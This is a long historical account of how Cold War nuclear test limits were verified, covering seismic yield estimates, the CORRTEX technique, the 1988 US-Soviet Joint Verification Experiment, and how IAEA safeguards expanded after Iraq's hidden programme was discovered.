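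The Office of Technology Assessment published a later calculation by Sykes and colleagues of the yields of the six largest tests in Kazakhstan from 1976 to 1986. With a correction of 0.35, P waves alone gave yields of 140 to 176 kilotons. Surface-wave measurements were available for two of the tests, and including them narrowed the range to 140 to 161 kilotons, with an average of 150. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimated yields above the 150-kiloton limit. The same method put roughly the same number of American tests above it. Livermore, which had no obvious interest in clearing the Soviet Union, also concluded from statistical studies that Soviet testers were observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons.

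Another check came from intelligence about Soviet missiles. Evernden and Marsh describe Sykes's argument about five tests at Novaya Zemlya before 1976, with magnitudes of 6.4 to 6.5. With the official correction of 0.2, their yields were 600 to 800 kilotons, a range that included no known Soviet warhead. With a correction of 0.35, they were 400 to 500 kilotons, which is within the CIA's estimate of 300 to 600 kilotons for the warheads on new Soviet missiles. The CIA reportedly made that estimate without using seismic data.

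Evernden and Marsh's results did not fully clear the Soviet Union of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit. Even with a correction of 0.45, they estimated that five large tests at Semipalatinsk had yields between about 155 and 195 kilotons, with an average of about 175. They thought that the bias might be larger still, or that local rock or small errors in the formula had distorted the result. They also allowed that the tests might have been somewhat over the limit, though they saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 kilotons rather than 150.

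Later data made serious violations look unlikely. In 1991 Sykes recalculated the yields at Shagan River, the part of the Semipalatinsk site where most of the suspect tests had taken place. He found that the largest test there was 193 kilotons, in July 1973, well before the limit applied. His formula was magnitude = 4.48 + 0.79 log(yield), which puts a 150-kiloton test at magnitude 6.2. For the same magnitude, the Nevada formula with the official correction of 0.2 would have given about 355 kilotons. The comparison is approximate because Sykes adjusted the magnitudes for station and location.

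The formula is based partly on yields that Soviet scientists had recently published for some of their older tests, but leaving those yields out made very little difference. On-site measurements also supported the seismic estimates. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom used earlier calibration curves to estimate the yield of a 1988 Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons. Both countries had measured that explosion on site, reportedly at 115 and 122 kilotons.

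### What does a factor of two mean?

Officials also argued that the treaty was unverifiable whether or not the Soviet Union had cheated, because seismic estimates were uncertain by a factor of two. A test estimated at 150 kilotons could have been anywhere from 75 to 300. The Nixon and Ford administrations had considered this good enough, reasoning that the United States would notice a sustained programme of oversized tests and that a single undetected test would gain the Soviet Union little. The accuracy they accepted was slightly worse than the later figure, because their factor of two covered only 90 percent of cases. Under the later 95 percent standard, it would have been a factor of about 2.5.

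In early 1987 Robert Barker, a senior Defense Department official who led the US negotiators on nuclear testing, testified to two Senate committees that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons "may have, with 95 percent probability, an actual yield as high as 300 ...". A listener could easily conclude that the Soviet Union could test at twice the limit and almost always avoid being caught.

But the 95 per cent refers to the whole range, and most errors are much smaller than the extremes. Half of all estimates of a 150-kiloton test should fall between about 118 and 190 kilotons. A country that cheated by testing at 300 kilotons had a 1-in-40 chance that the explosion would be measured at 150 kilotons or less, and an equal chance that it would be measured at 600 or more. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan made this point at one of the hearings, suggesting that a test intended to be 300 kilotons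 might be measured at 450.

The figure of 1 in 40 slightly understates Barker's case. As the Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged, a cheat needs only an estimate low enough to pass as measurement error, not one of 150 kilotons or less. If the United States would challenge only estimates above 190 kilotons, a 300-kiloton test would escape about one time in ten. Barker's testimony that the treaty could not deny the Soviet Union such tests "at least occasionally" was therefore fair. But two such tests would both escape only about one time in a hundred, so a whole programme of them would be very risky.

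In June 1988 William Burns, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, went further than Barker. He told a House committee that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and he used this lack of proof as his reason for saying that violations were likely.

The Heritage Foundation made a different mistake. It reasoned that because analysts had already halved their estimates once, the true uncertainty must be close to a factor of four if the Soviet tests were legal. But correcting a bias does not make estimates more scattered. The exact size of the bias was uncertain, but by much less than a factor of four.

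### Better estimates from several kinds of wave

The factor of two was also out of date, because it assumed that analysts would use only P waves. Rayleigh waves provide a second estimate. A third comes from Lg waves, which the Earth's crust traps and guides over long distances. If the random errors in these methods are independent, they will partly cancel out when analysts average the results. For methods that are equally good, the combined uncertainty factor is

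F = K^(1/√Z)

where K is the uncertainty factor of each method and Z is the number of methods. One method with a factor of 2.0 stays at 2.0, two bring it down to 1.6, and three to 1.5.

The Defense Department's research agency tested the idea on Nevada explosions. P waves alone had an uncertainty factor of 1.45, Lg waves 1.74, and a measure of the explosion's force calculated from surface waves 2.13. A weighted average reduced the factor to 1.33. The less precise methods still helped because their errors were independent of those in the P waves.

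Most seismologists thought the same approach would give an uncertainty factor of 1.5 to 1.6 for Soviet tests around 150 kilotons. Averaging could not remove the uncertainty about the bias, but the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that calibrating the Soviet site with explosions of known yield would reduce the factor to 1.3. The Reagan administration claimed the same accuracy for CORRTEX, the on-site method it wanted to use instead. But nobody had formally adopted the combined measurement, so officials kept telling Congress that the uncertainty was a factor of two.

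The difference between uncertainty factors of 1.3 and 2 is smaller than it sounds. With a factor of 1.3, 95 per cent of estimates of a 150-kiloton test will fall between about 115 and 195 kilotons. With a factor of 2, half will still fall in almost the same range. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that the choice of confidence level is arbitrary and can make two monitoring systems look similar or very different.

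### Why did the error last so long?

The treaty contained a remedy for the bias. After ratification, each side would have to give the other the yields of two tests from every geologically distinct part of its test sites. President Ford sent the treaty to the Senate in July 1976, but President Carter withdrew it to pursue a complete ban, partly because he feared that opponents would attach conditions to ratification that would block one. The two sides did not exchange the data until June 1988. In the meantime, senators hesitated to ratify a treaty that they thought the United States could not verify, and without ratification the United States did not get the data that would have made verification easier. The data might not have settled the argument. The Heritage Foundation objected that the Soviet Union could supply false yields, and many technical experts also doubted the value of figures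 that nobody could check.

Critics of the government blamed politics. Evernden went furthest, writing in *Lies that stopped a test ban* (1988) that the accusations "were known to be false when first made". That is too strong, because Evernden and Marsh had themselves left open the possibility of tests at about 175 kilotons. But by the 1980s there was no good seismological reason to believe in tests at 300 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine, who clearly favored a test ban, argue that the institutions that judged whether the United States could verify test limits had a conflict of interest, because they also opposed further limits. In their view, the long delay in ratification had more to do with disagreement about the benefits of limiting tests than with verification.

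Hafemeister's account of the government's deliberations supports a version of the charge of politics. In 1987 six agencies considered whether the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty, which depended on the size of the bias. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense thought it had. The State Department, the CIA and the Department of Energy disagreed. The Energy Department was responsible for the American weapons laboratories and had as much reason as anyone to want testing to continue, so its dissent counts heavily against the original charge. President Reagan broke the tie in favour of a "likely" violation. Hafemeister believes he did so to relieve the pressure on the United States to accept Mikhail Gorbachev's proposal for a complete test ban.

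In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the word "likely" and said only that "past evidence suggested" that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. Seismologists had demonstrated the bias almost twenty years earlier. Hafemeister thought that only the on-site measurements of 1988 made the government change its position, and that a more open scientific debate would have changed it without them.

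## Did the 1988 joint experiment rescue or sideline seismic monitoring?

The 1988 on-site measurements grew out of a dispute about how to check the 150-kiloton limit. From 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to supplement or replace distant seismometers with CORRTEX (Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments), an American technique that estimates a bomb's yield from a cable buried a few metres away. The Soviet Union favoured seismology and wanted a complete test ban. In August and September 1988 the two governments used both methods to measure one explosion in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan.

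### A cable beside the bomb

Lamb (1988) explains the technique in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*. Engineers lower the nuclear device down a shaft, to about 650 metres for an explosion near the limit, and fill the shaft in. The monitoring team drills a second shaft, called a satellite hole, about ten metres away and slightly deeper, and lowers a coaxial cable into it. Equipment at the surface sends electrical pulses down the cable, as often as every 10 microseconds. When the bomb explodes, a shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes more and more of the cable. Each pulse bounces back from the point where the crushed section begins, so analysts can use its return time to work out how much cable was left and how far the shock wave had travelled at that moment.

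A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave. To turn the measurements into a yield, analysts use an empirical formula from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory:

R = 6.29 × W^(1/3) × (t / W^(1/3))^0.475

R is the distance of the shock wave from the explosion in metres, W the yield in kilotons, and t the time since the explosion in milliseconds. At one millisecond, the formula gives a distance of 15.1 metres for a 150-kiloton explosion and 17.1 metres for a 300-kiloton one. Since doubling the yield moves the shock wave by only two metres, the team has to know exactly where the cable is. Near the limit, an error of one metre changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The electronics can locate the crushed end to within about five centimetres, but the cable may not run straight down its hole. If analysts don't allow for that, they will think the shock wave travelled faster than it did and overestimate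 the yield.

The formula also works only in some kinds of rock and for a few milliseconds. In the rocks where the United States had tested, mostly in Nevada, shock waves spread at similar rates during that interval, for reasons that physicists did not fully understand in 1988. Van der Vink and Paine use Piledriver, a 62-kiloton American test in granite, to show how much the choice of interval matters. When analysts averaged the estimates over 4.5 milliseconds of data, they got 110 kilotons. When they used a narrower interval, which they knew how to choose because of earlier tests, they got 60. Lamb found that the formula gave only about 60 per cent of the true yield for a small explosion in loose sediment.

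Even the container holding the bomb can distort the result. If the device sits at one end of a long canister, energy rushes towards the other end and can change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. A country measuring its own tests knows how it arranged the hardware, but a foreign team needs permission to inspect the canister and limits on the canister's size.

Officials called CORRTEX a "direct" measurement, in contrast to seismology. Lamb, van der Vink and Paine reject the distinction, because both methods infer the yield from the motion of rock and both can have systematic errors. CORRTEX avoided the error that had inflated estimates of Soviet yields, since its signal didn't pass through the deep rock under the test site. But it still depended on the properties of the rock around the bomb.

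In August 1986 the administration predicted that CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites. The prediction relied on four trials in Nevada with the cable in a satellite hole. It applied only to explosions above 50 kilotons in types of rock in which the United States had tested, a condition that officials often left out in public. About 100 other tests had used CORRTEX with the cable in the bomb's own shaft, but Lamb knew of no comprehensive review of the method's accuracy.

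The Office of Technology Assessment found that well-calibrated seismology could be about as accurate, but administration witnesses told a House committee that the office's study was "flawed". According to van der Vink and Paine, the committee asked for technical evidence and received none, and its chairman complained in a foreword to the published hearing that the charges were unsubstantiated.

The methods also differed in which tests they could monitor. CORRTEX cannot find a secret test, because the monitoring team must know the location weeks in advance. Drilling and preparation typically take eight to ten weeks, and foreign personnel would have to be there to watch. Even for announced tests, the method becomes impractical at low yields. For explosions of 1 to 10 kilotons, the satellite hole would have to be within two to five metres of the bomb's shaft, which was at or beyond the limit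 of what drillers could do in 1988. CORRTEX was therefore of no use for monitoring a complete ban and of little use for one that allowed only very small tests, while seismometers could help with both.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk. In return, Soviet scientists would help operate three stations around the Nevada test site. The scientist who negotiated the agreement for the American group said in a talk that its purpose was to show that seismometers inside a country could verify a test ban there (Cochran, 1987, *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*).

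Berger, Brune and colleagues, in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, report that American university researchers set up the first station in Kazakhstan on 9 July. It was the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet nuclear test site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). Cochran told reporters that the project had strong Soviet support. Pairs of American scientists were to take turns living at the station. In a July press report, *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*, the Academy's vice-president, Yevgeny Velikhov, said the project was private because Washington had not proposed joint work.

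At first the stations had no Soviet nuclear tests to record. Gorbachev had stopped testing in August 1985 and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined it. The Reagan administration declined, and Soviet tests resumed in February 1987. In June the two organisations agreed to relocate the three stations and add two more. In September their scientists set off three large chemical explosions near the test site to study how well the stations could detect them.

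The stations alone could not settle the argument about Soviet yields, because seismologists also needed to know the true size of some of the explosions they recorded. The stations mostly showed that the Soviet government would let Americans run instruments next to its main test site. Researchers in the 1970s had concentrated on P waves, which distant stations can detect, partly because they did not expect to have stations inside the Soviet Union. With stations there, they could also make better use of surface waves and waves that travel through the Earth's crust.

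Members of Congress tried to build on this opening in July 1987 by proposing that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government seemed willing, but the White House rejected the plan during negotiations over the defence bill. That same year Robert Barker of the Defense Department told the Senate that seismologists had "no hard data" for estimating Soviet yields. In June 1988 the administration told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that comparing data from seismic stations on Soviet territory with CORRTEX data would serve no practical purpose. It also complained that there were not enough data to support seismologists' claims of accuracy. That objection seems hard to meet without the comparison the administration had just dismissed.

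Scientists found another way to expand the network in April 1988, when IRIS (a consortium of American universities) and the Geological Survey started a Joint Seismic Program with the Soviet Academy. By the time the governments carried out their own experiment, they were no longer the only ones taking measurements at the two test sites.

### Two explosions, two methods

The Soviet Union suggested joint experiments in April 1987, according to Lamb. It originally proposed that each country supply the bomb exploded at the other's site. The visitors could then have checked both kinds of measurement against their own estimate of the yield, based on the bomb's design.

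The governments chose a less revealing experiment. Each country exploded its own bomb, and they agreed to treat the estimate from the cable in the bomb's shaft as the true yield. CORRTEX and the similar Soviet techniques are called hydrodynamic methods because the shock wave is at first strong enough to make rock behave like a fluid. Since the agreed yield was itself a hydrodynamic estimate, the experiment could show whether seismic and hydrodynamic estimates agreed, but not which was right if they differed. Chemical analysis of radioactive debris could have provided an independent answer, but it might also have revealed secrets about the bomb's design.

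Reagan and Gorbachev approved the Joint Verification Experiment at their Washington summit in December 1987. In January 1988, 20 testing experts from each country visited the other's test site. On 31 May, the two governments signed an agreement that ran to 105 pages with its annex. It let each side place cables in the bomb's shaft and in a satellite hole, and record the explosions at five designated distant seismic stations of its own. Each side also gave the other geological data and the yields of five earlier tests to help calibrate those records.

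Hydrodynamic monitoring took much more equipment than CORRTEX's electrical unit, which *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, describes as the size of a suitcase. The US Air Force flew 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment to Semipalatinsk in July 1988, including an 11-ton container of recording instruments, according to captions in the photo collection *JVE at Nevada Test Site*.

The United States exploded its bomb, code-named Kearsarge, in Nevada on 17 August. Its designers reportedly expected about 140 kilotons. The two CORRTEX cables measured about 155 and 163, both above the treaty limit. Soviet seismometers thousands of kilometres away indicated 140, and Lamb says the American seismic network reportedly did too. The State Department nevertheless declared the test had complied with the treaty, and the chief American negotiator, Paul Robinson, said the yield was clearly below the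 threshold. On 15 September the Soviet news agency TASS reported the results under the headline "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'".

The Nevada readings did not show that CORRTEX had failed. If the true yield was 140 kilotons, accuracy to within a factor of 1.3 allows readings up to 182. But the State Department had claimed accuracy to within 15 per cent for Nevada, which would allow only 161. Lamb calculated that, with this accuracy, there was about a 1-in-300 chance of getting one reading above 150 and another above 160. The calculation treats the readings as independent, although both cables measured the same explosion in the same area. A shared error would make the result less surprising, but it would also mean that the second cable gave less protection against error than it seemed to. The Energy Department reportedly decided to analyse the debris to get a better estimate.

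The Soviet Union exploded its bomb near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Sykes and Ekstrom estimated the yield at 113 kilotons from distant seismic records, while on-site measurements gave 115 and 122. Their estimate had an uncertainty factor of 1.62 at 95 per cent confidence, so the true yield could have been anywhere from about 70 to 183 kilotons. The close agreement was therefore partly luck, and a single explosion could not prove that seismology was always that accurate. But the result was evidence against errors as large as those that had made earlier Soviet tests look like violations.

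Ringdal and Marshall (1989), in *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions*, got a similar result, 113 to 117 kilotons. They combined three seismic measures from instrument arrays in several countries. To fix the scale, they used a 1965 Soviet explosion that had dug a reservoir and whose yield they estimated at 111 kilotons. They also found that explosions in the south-western part of the Shagan River site produced relatively stronger P waves than those in the north-east. Ignoring this difference of 0.15 magnitude units could change a yield estimate by almost half. Even a correction for the whole site could therefore be too crude, so they wanted independently confirmed yields for more explosions.

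The United States could have collected better seismic data in Kazakhstan by recording the explosion at nearby stations, but it chose not to. Lamb attributes this to a strong US preference for hydrodynamic methods. The Soviet Union, in contrast, reportedly used records from the private stations near Nevada as well as its cables and distant seismometers.

On the day of the second explosion, the White House announced that the experiments had shown that CORRTEX, "our preferred method", was effective. It added that the Soviet Union should now be able to accept routine use of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988). Seismologists had not yet had time to publish their comparison. Their evidence improved the following year, when a Soviet journal published the yields of many earlier tests. A seismic array in Norway had recorded crustal waves from four of these explosions, and all four measurements fell within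 the factor of 1.3 that the administration claimed for CORRTEX.

The joint experiment and the five earlier Soviet tests might have given researchers six more data points for this comparison. According to van der Vink and Paine, the US government refused to release the yields even though the Soviet Union had given permission. Private groups sued for the data, but the court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union dissolved.

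### What the 1990 protocol required

The governments did not have to choose one method. The treaty's formal title is the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), and its new protocol of 1990 gave each country the following rights over the other's tests:

| Planned yield | What the other country could do |
|---|---|
| More than 50 kilotons | Measure the yield by the hydrodynamic method, the seismic method or both. If it did not use the hydrodynamic method, it could carry out an on-site inspection |
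| More than 35 and up to 50 kilotons | Carry out an on-site inspection to check the test conditions |
| Any yield | Use its own satellites and distant seismometers |

Each country also had the right to a minimum number of hydrodynamic measurements each year. If one country carried out fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in any of the treaty's first five years, the other could still use the method on two of that year's largest tests. After five years the minimum fell to one a year, unless the parties agreed otherwise. These rights were meant to build confidence and to improve each country's other monitoring methods. On-site measurements of known explosions could help calibrate seismometers even when no one suspected a violation.

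The protocol also dealt with the main security objection to CORRTEX. A cable close to a bomb can pick up its electromagnetic pulse, which contains information about the design. The testing country therefore supplied a device, of a type both sides had approved, to block signals unrelated to the yield measurement. No more than 35 foreign personnel could work on the hydrodynamic measurements at a standard test. Afterwards they had to make two identical copies of the data, and the testing country chose which one to keep. These rules let the visitors trust the measurement without unlimited access to the bomb.

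For tests in unusual arrangements, where the shock wave might be hard to interpret, the monitoring country could demand a second test in a standard arrangement. It could measure the standard test on site and compare the seismic signals from the two. Here the hydrodynamic method was useful mainly for calibrating a seismic measurement. Lamb had suggested limiting CORRTEX to this use, and argued that doing so would bring many of the benefits of routine monitoring without the cost and intrusion.

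On 25 September 1990 the Senate unanimously approved ratification of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and its companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions. The vote suggests that verification was no longer a serious obstacle, but senators also had little else to dispute. Their leaders had agreed to bar amendments, and the resolution supported both continued weapons testing and negotiations towards a complete ban. The Bush administration said it would need an unspecified period of experience with the treaties before considering further limits.

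The treaty came into force on 11 December 1990, but its new monitoring rights applied only to tests at least 200 days later, from the end of June 1991. The last Soviet test had taken place on 24 October 1990, so the United States could never use CORRTEX on a Soviet test under the treaty, a right it had sought for seven years.

The seismic network kept growing. By the early 1990s the Joint Seismic Program had 11 stations operating across the former Soviet Union, from Lovozero in the Arctic to Yuzhno-Sakhalinsk in the Far East, and was installing seven more. A similar number of stations in the United States sent data to Russia. One of the planned sites was Borovoye in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had built an observatory in the 1960s partly to monitor American tests. *Report of a visit to the Borovoye Geophysical Observatory* (Richards and Ekstrom, 1991) documents the opening of that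 station to foreign scientists. Kazakhstan's Institute of Geophysical Researches took over Borovoye and three other former Soviet observatories in 1994, and they are now part of its network.

### Did the experiment end the quarrel?

Many accounts credit the joint experiment for the treaty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) says the experiment's success led to ratification. *Joint Verification Experiment*, an online history of cooperation between American and Russian weapons laboratories, says the experiment built the confidence that made ratification possible. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, thought personal contact with American nuclear physicists mattered more than the monitoring procedures. Evgeny Avrorin, a Soviet weapons scientist who also took part, recalled an American colleague saying he could no longer imagine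 the two countries starting a war.

The timing fits this explanation. Washington weakened its charge of "likely" Soviet violations in February 1990, and the Senate approved the treaty seven months later. The experiment also gave seismologists their first yield for a large Soviet explosion that both governments had measured on site. Academic seismologists had published good estimates before 1988, but these relied on assumptions about the rock under Kazakhstan, which officials could dismiss more easily than measurements from their own equipment.

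Still, seismologists knew before the experiment that their methods worked. They had already found the bias in the American estimates, and the treaty had included a way to calibrate the test sites since 1974. The experiment provided evidence that officials were willing to accept, and it built working relationships between the people who would have to carry out the inspections. Negotiators then needed almost two more years to settle the details. The experiment rescued seismic monitoring politically more than technically.

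### Was CORRTEX a way to delay a full ban?

Some of the people who promoted CORRTEX also wanted it because it could help them resist a complete test ban. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post on nuclear arms control, wrote in September 1988 that some officials regarded its "inherent limitations" as virtues. Van der Vink and Paine quote him as saying that these officials thought time spent on methods irrelevant to a complete ban would make demands for one easier to resist. Gaffney himself warned that a ban would damage American security, so this account came from an opponent of a ban. White House officials also privately told *Scientific American* that they hoped an appearance of progress would weaken the push for a test ban.

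These statements are good evidence that some officials wanted delay, though they don't show that everyone involved did. The administration's treatment of seismic data makes the charge more convincing. It rejected the 12-station plan, declined to record the Kazakhstan explosion from nearby and withheld yields that could have helped calibrate seismic estimates. If it had only wanted to measure Soviet tests more accurately, it would have had good reason to do the opposite.

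The accuracy requirement raises a similar doubt. Earlier administrations had considered a factor of two adequate, but Reagan's wanted a factor of 1.3. Lamb calculated that with that accuracy, a single 164-kiloton explosion would have only a one-in-four chance of appearing to comply with the limit. The administration never explained why it needed to detect such a small excess, which was unlikely to matter militarily. Lamb worried that the public would come to expect the same accuracy in any future agreement, whether or not it was useful.

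There were also honest reasons to want CORRTEX. It offered a check that did not depend on the disputed correction for deep rock, and it would establish the principle that foreigners could inspect a nuclear test site. Some officials may have valued it for these reasons while also hoping that it would delay a ban. The administration was open about wanting to keep testing. On the day of the Nevada explosion, the White House said in a statement held by the Reagan Library that the United States must continue testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons.

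That openness suggests that CORRTEX was not the main cause of the delay. Reagan had declined to resume negotiations on a complete ban early in his presidency and to join Gorbachev's moratorium in 1985. He would probably have opposed a complete ban even if seismologists could have measured every Soviet test perfectly. CORRTEX made that policy easier to defend, since the United States could say it was working on the problem. It also shaped the negotiations. In September 1987 the two countries agreed to settle verification of the existing treaties first and discuss further limits only after ratification, which gave the less ambitious treaty several years of attention.

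### What did Gorbachev's policy change?

The Soviet Union accepted American instruments at its test sites after its government had changed and Gorbachev wanted agreements with the United States badly enough to allow unusual access. The technology alone cannot explain the timing. American engineers had developed CORRTEX in the late 1970s, the Reagan administration had been asking to use it since 1983, and the method was not much less intrusive in 1987 than it had been before.

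A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine in 1990 that, after the moratorium failed to persuade Washington, Soviet negotiators mainly wanted "not to offend" the Reagan and Bush administrations because they hoped for agreements on long-range nuclear weapons and on conventional forces in Europe. On this account, the Soviet Union accepted CORRTEX as a concession within a larger bargain. Van der Vink and Paine also speculate, based on how warmly Soviet weapons scientists responded to the American proposal, that those scientists may have welcomed the method as a way to divert domestic pressure for a test ban.

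The Soviet Union had agreed to some monitoring before Gorbachev took power. The 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions allowed hydrodynamic measurements of some large groups of explosions. In 1979, Leonid Brezhnev's government accepted an American proposal for a seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow. The United States then refused to supply the equipment because it had restricted technology exports after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan. American export restrictions, as well as Soviet secrecy, therefore hindered better monitoring before 1985. Gorbachev turned these limited promises into actual access, first for private scientists and then for the American government.

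The private project also needed this political permission. Amramina and Pilipenko argue in *The Soviet-American Project*, a Russian history of the stations, that non-governmental organisations can achieve what politicians cannot. The American scientists did reach an agreement that their own government had not sought, but they could not have put seismometers beside a closed nuclear test site without the Soviet state's consent. Their independence mattered most in the United States, where they could act while the administration refused to.

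Politics also determined what happened to the test sites after the experiment, and none of the decisions required a more accurate estimate of a 150-kiloton explosion. In February 1989 two Soviet tests accidentally released radioactive material, which drifted over a town near Semipalatinsk. A popular movement in Kazakhstan demanded that the government close the site. The Soviet government held its last test there in October 1989 and announced in early 1990 that it would phase out testing in Kazakhstan. The site closed permanently in August 1991. Gorbachev declared another testing moratorium in October 1991, and the US Congress imposed one on American tests in 1992.

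The halt in testing made seismic monitoring more useful than CORRTEX. CORRTEX had been designed to measure large tests that a country announced in advance, and these no longer took place in the former Soviet Union. The seismic stations could still monitor for unannounced explosions, and they also recorded earthquakes, which gave scientists a reason to keep them running.

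## What did Iraq's undetected nuclear programme do to international inspections?

CORRTEX was useless against an unannounced nuclear test. The inspectors who check civilian nuclear programmes had much the same weakness until 1991, because they routinely visited only places that governments had declared. They uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme only after that year's Gulf War, and over the next six years governments gave them a new measuring technique and much wider access.

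### What inspectors checked before 1991

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 commits all but five of its members not to acquire nuclear weapons. Those members must accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody is using their nuclear material for weapons. Under the standard 1971 agreement, a state tells the IAEA which facilities hold nuclear material and how much each one has. Inspectors compare these accounts with what they find. According to Baker, they count containers, measure radiation, take samples, use surveillance cameras and check that buildings match their declared designs. They typically visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could make a bomb from the material.

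This system is hard to cheat at the sites it covers. Suppose a state has taken some plutonium from a tenth of the containers in a large store, and an inspector picks n containers at random to measure precisely. The chance that at least one of them is short is 1 − 0.9^n, which reaches 90 per cent when n is 22. The IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detection for the most sensitive material. But however many containers the inspector samples, they all come from buildings on the list, so the method can't check material kept anywhere else.

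Baker collected experts' explanations of why negotiators accepted such a gap. The negotiators apparently expected national intelligence agencies to find and report any secret plants, and thought most states would find it too difficult to build a complete chain of nuclear facilities on their own. Baker points out that the experts cite little evidence for either explanation. Worries about sovereignty probably mattered too. According to an IAEA report that Baker quotes, governments in the early days would have considered even short-notice inspections an unacceptable intrusion.

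The safeguards agreement covered more material than inspectors checked in practice. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years*, a paper named after the IAEA's reference number for the standard agreement, quotes former American inspectors who said publicly that their role was limited to declared material. But the agreement gives the IAEA both the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all the material in a state's peaceful nuclear activities. The agency therefore had legal authority over hidden material but no routine way of looking for it.

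### The rest of Tuwaitha

Before the war, the IAEA knew only what it had learned from inspecting declared facilities at Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre twice a year, according to Thome (1992), a former member of the team that planned the post-war inspections. Inspectors had seen two reactors, a small store and a small plant for making fuel. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, quotes the head of the inspection team, Dimitri Perricos, on the team's surprise at the size of the centre. Iraq had done most of its secret development work in an area of the centre that safeguards inspectors had never entered.

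UN Security Council Resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms in April 1991, required Iraq to let the IAEA inspect sites it had not declared. The first inspection began on 15 May. By then Iraq had given the agency a reasonably accurate list of the assets in its declared peaceful programme, but had left out the sites built for the secret one, such as Al Tarmiya and Al Atheer. The IAEA reported later that year that Iraqis had removed material even after the chief inspector ordered them to leave everything in place. Photographs strengthened the suspicion that the material came from a uranium enrichment programme.

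By the end of the second inspection, the team had concluded that Iraq was enriching uranium by electromagnetic separation. This method sends electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of the lighter atoms needed for a bomb more sharply than those of the heavier ones. The Security Council sent a high-level delegation, including the head of the IAEA, to Iraq from 29 June to 4 July.

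### Using the powers it already had

In 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees it, reaffirmed that the agency could ask for special inspections of undeclared sites without a new treaty. Soon afterwards, the agency's first inspections in North Korea showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) treats this discovery, along with Iraq's undetected programme, as evidence of how limited the old system was. When North Korea refused a special inspection, the IAEA reported it to the Security Council. The diplomacy that followed did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, but the inspectors had caught a false declaration.

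A second improvement was environmental sampling, in which inspectors look for traces of nuclear work. They wipe a cotton cloth over walls, equipment or ventilation ducts, seal it in a bag and send it to a laboratory. Almost any work with uranium or plutonium releases particles that are too small to see and very hard to clean away completely. A uranium particle a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs a few trillionths of a gram, but a laboratory can measure its isotopes, the variants of an element that differ in mass.

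The proportions of these isotopes depend on what people have done with the material. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Fuel for most power stations contains 3 to 5 per cent, and uranium for weapons usually contains about 90 per cent. If a plant's owners have declared that they enrich uranium only to 5 per cent, they will struggle to explain a particle enriched to 60 per cent. Laboratories can also estimate when someone last purified a batch of plutonium, because one of its isotopes decays into americium at a known rate.

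Sampling a few particles cannot show how much material a state has made, and the particles may have arrived on second-hand equipment. Inspectors also have to sample the right building, and Baker thinks the IAEA needs tips from national intelligence agencies to choose it. The negotiators of 1971 were in a sense right to rely on those agencies, but they had given inspectors very limited means of following up a tip.

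Iran's case shows the method's strengths and weaknesses. Between 2018 and early 2021, the IAEA gained access to three suspected sites that Iran had not declared, after tips from other states about at least some of them. Samples from all three contained uranium particles from human activity, which Iran struggled to explain. Baker counts this as a successful detection of undeclared work, although it is unclear how long the IAEA took to find out. Inspectors could not tell from the particles exactly what the work had been. In June 2026 the IAEA told its board that Iran was still not engaging with it on its unresolved questions (IAEA 2026).

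### Programme 93+2 and the Additional Protocol

In 1991 the IAEA also began a wider review of how to detect undeclared material and activities. The review drew on experience in South Africa, which had built nuclear weapons, dismantled them and then asked the agency to assess the end of the programme. Member states had kept the agency's budget nearly flat for years, so the agency also used the review to look for savings. In 1993 this work became Programme 93+2, named so because officials hoped to finish in two years, before a major treaty conference in 1995.

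The programme had two parts. Part I consisted of measures that the IAEA could take under existing agreements, including environmental sampling at sites that inspectors already visited. Part II needed new legal authority, which came in the Model Additional Protocol that the board approved in 1997, according to training material from PNNL (the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory). A state that accepts the protocol adds it to its existing agreement.

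| | Standard agreement alone | With an Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What a state must declare | Facilities that hold nuclear material, except mines, mills and some waste sites | Also mines and mills, other buildings on nuclear sites, research without nuclear material, factories for equipment such as centrifuges, and closed facilities |
| Where inspectors can go | Declared facilities, and elsewhere only by special inspection | Also the additional places above, usually at 24 hours' notice, and other locations to take environmental samples |
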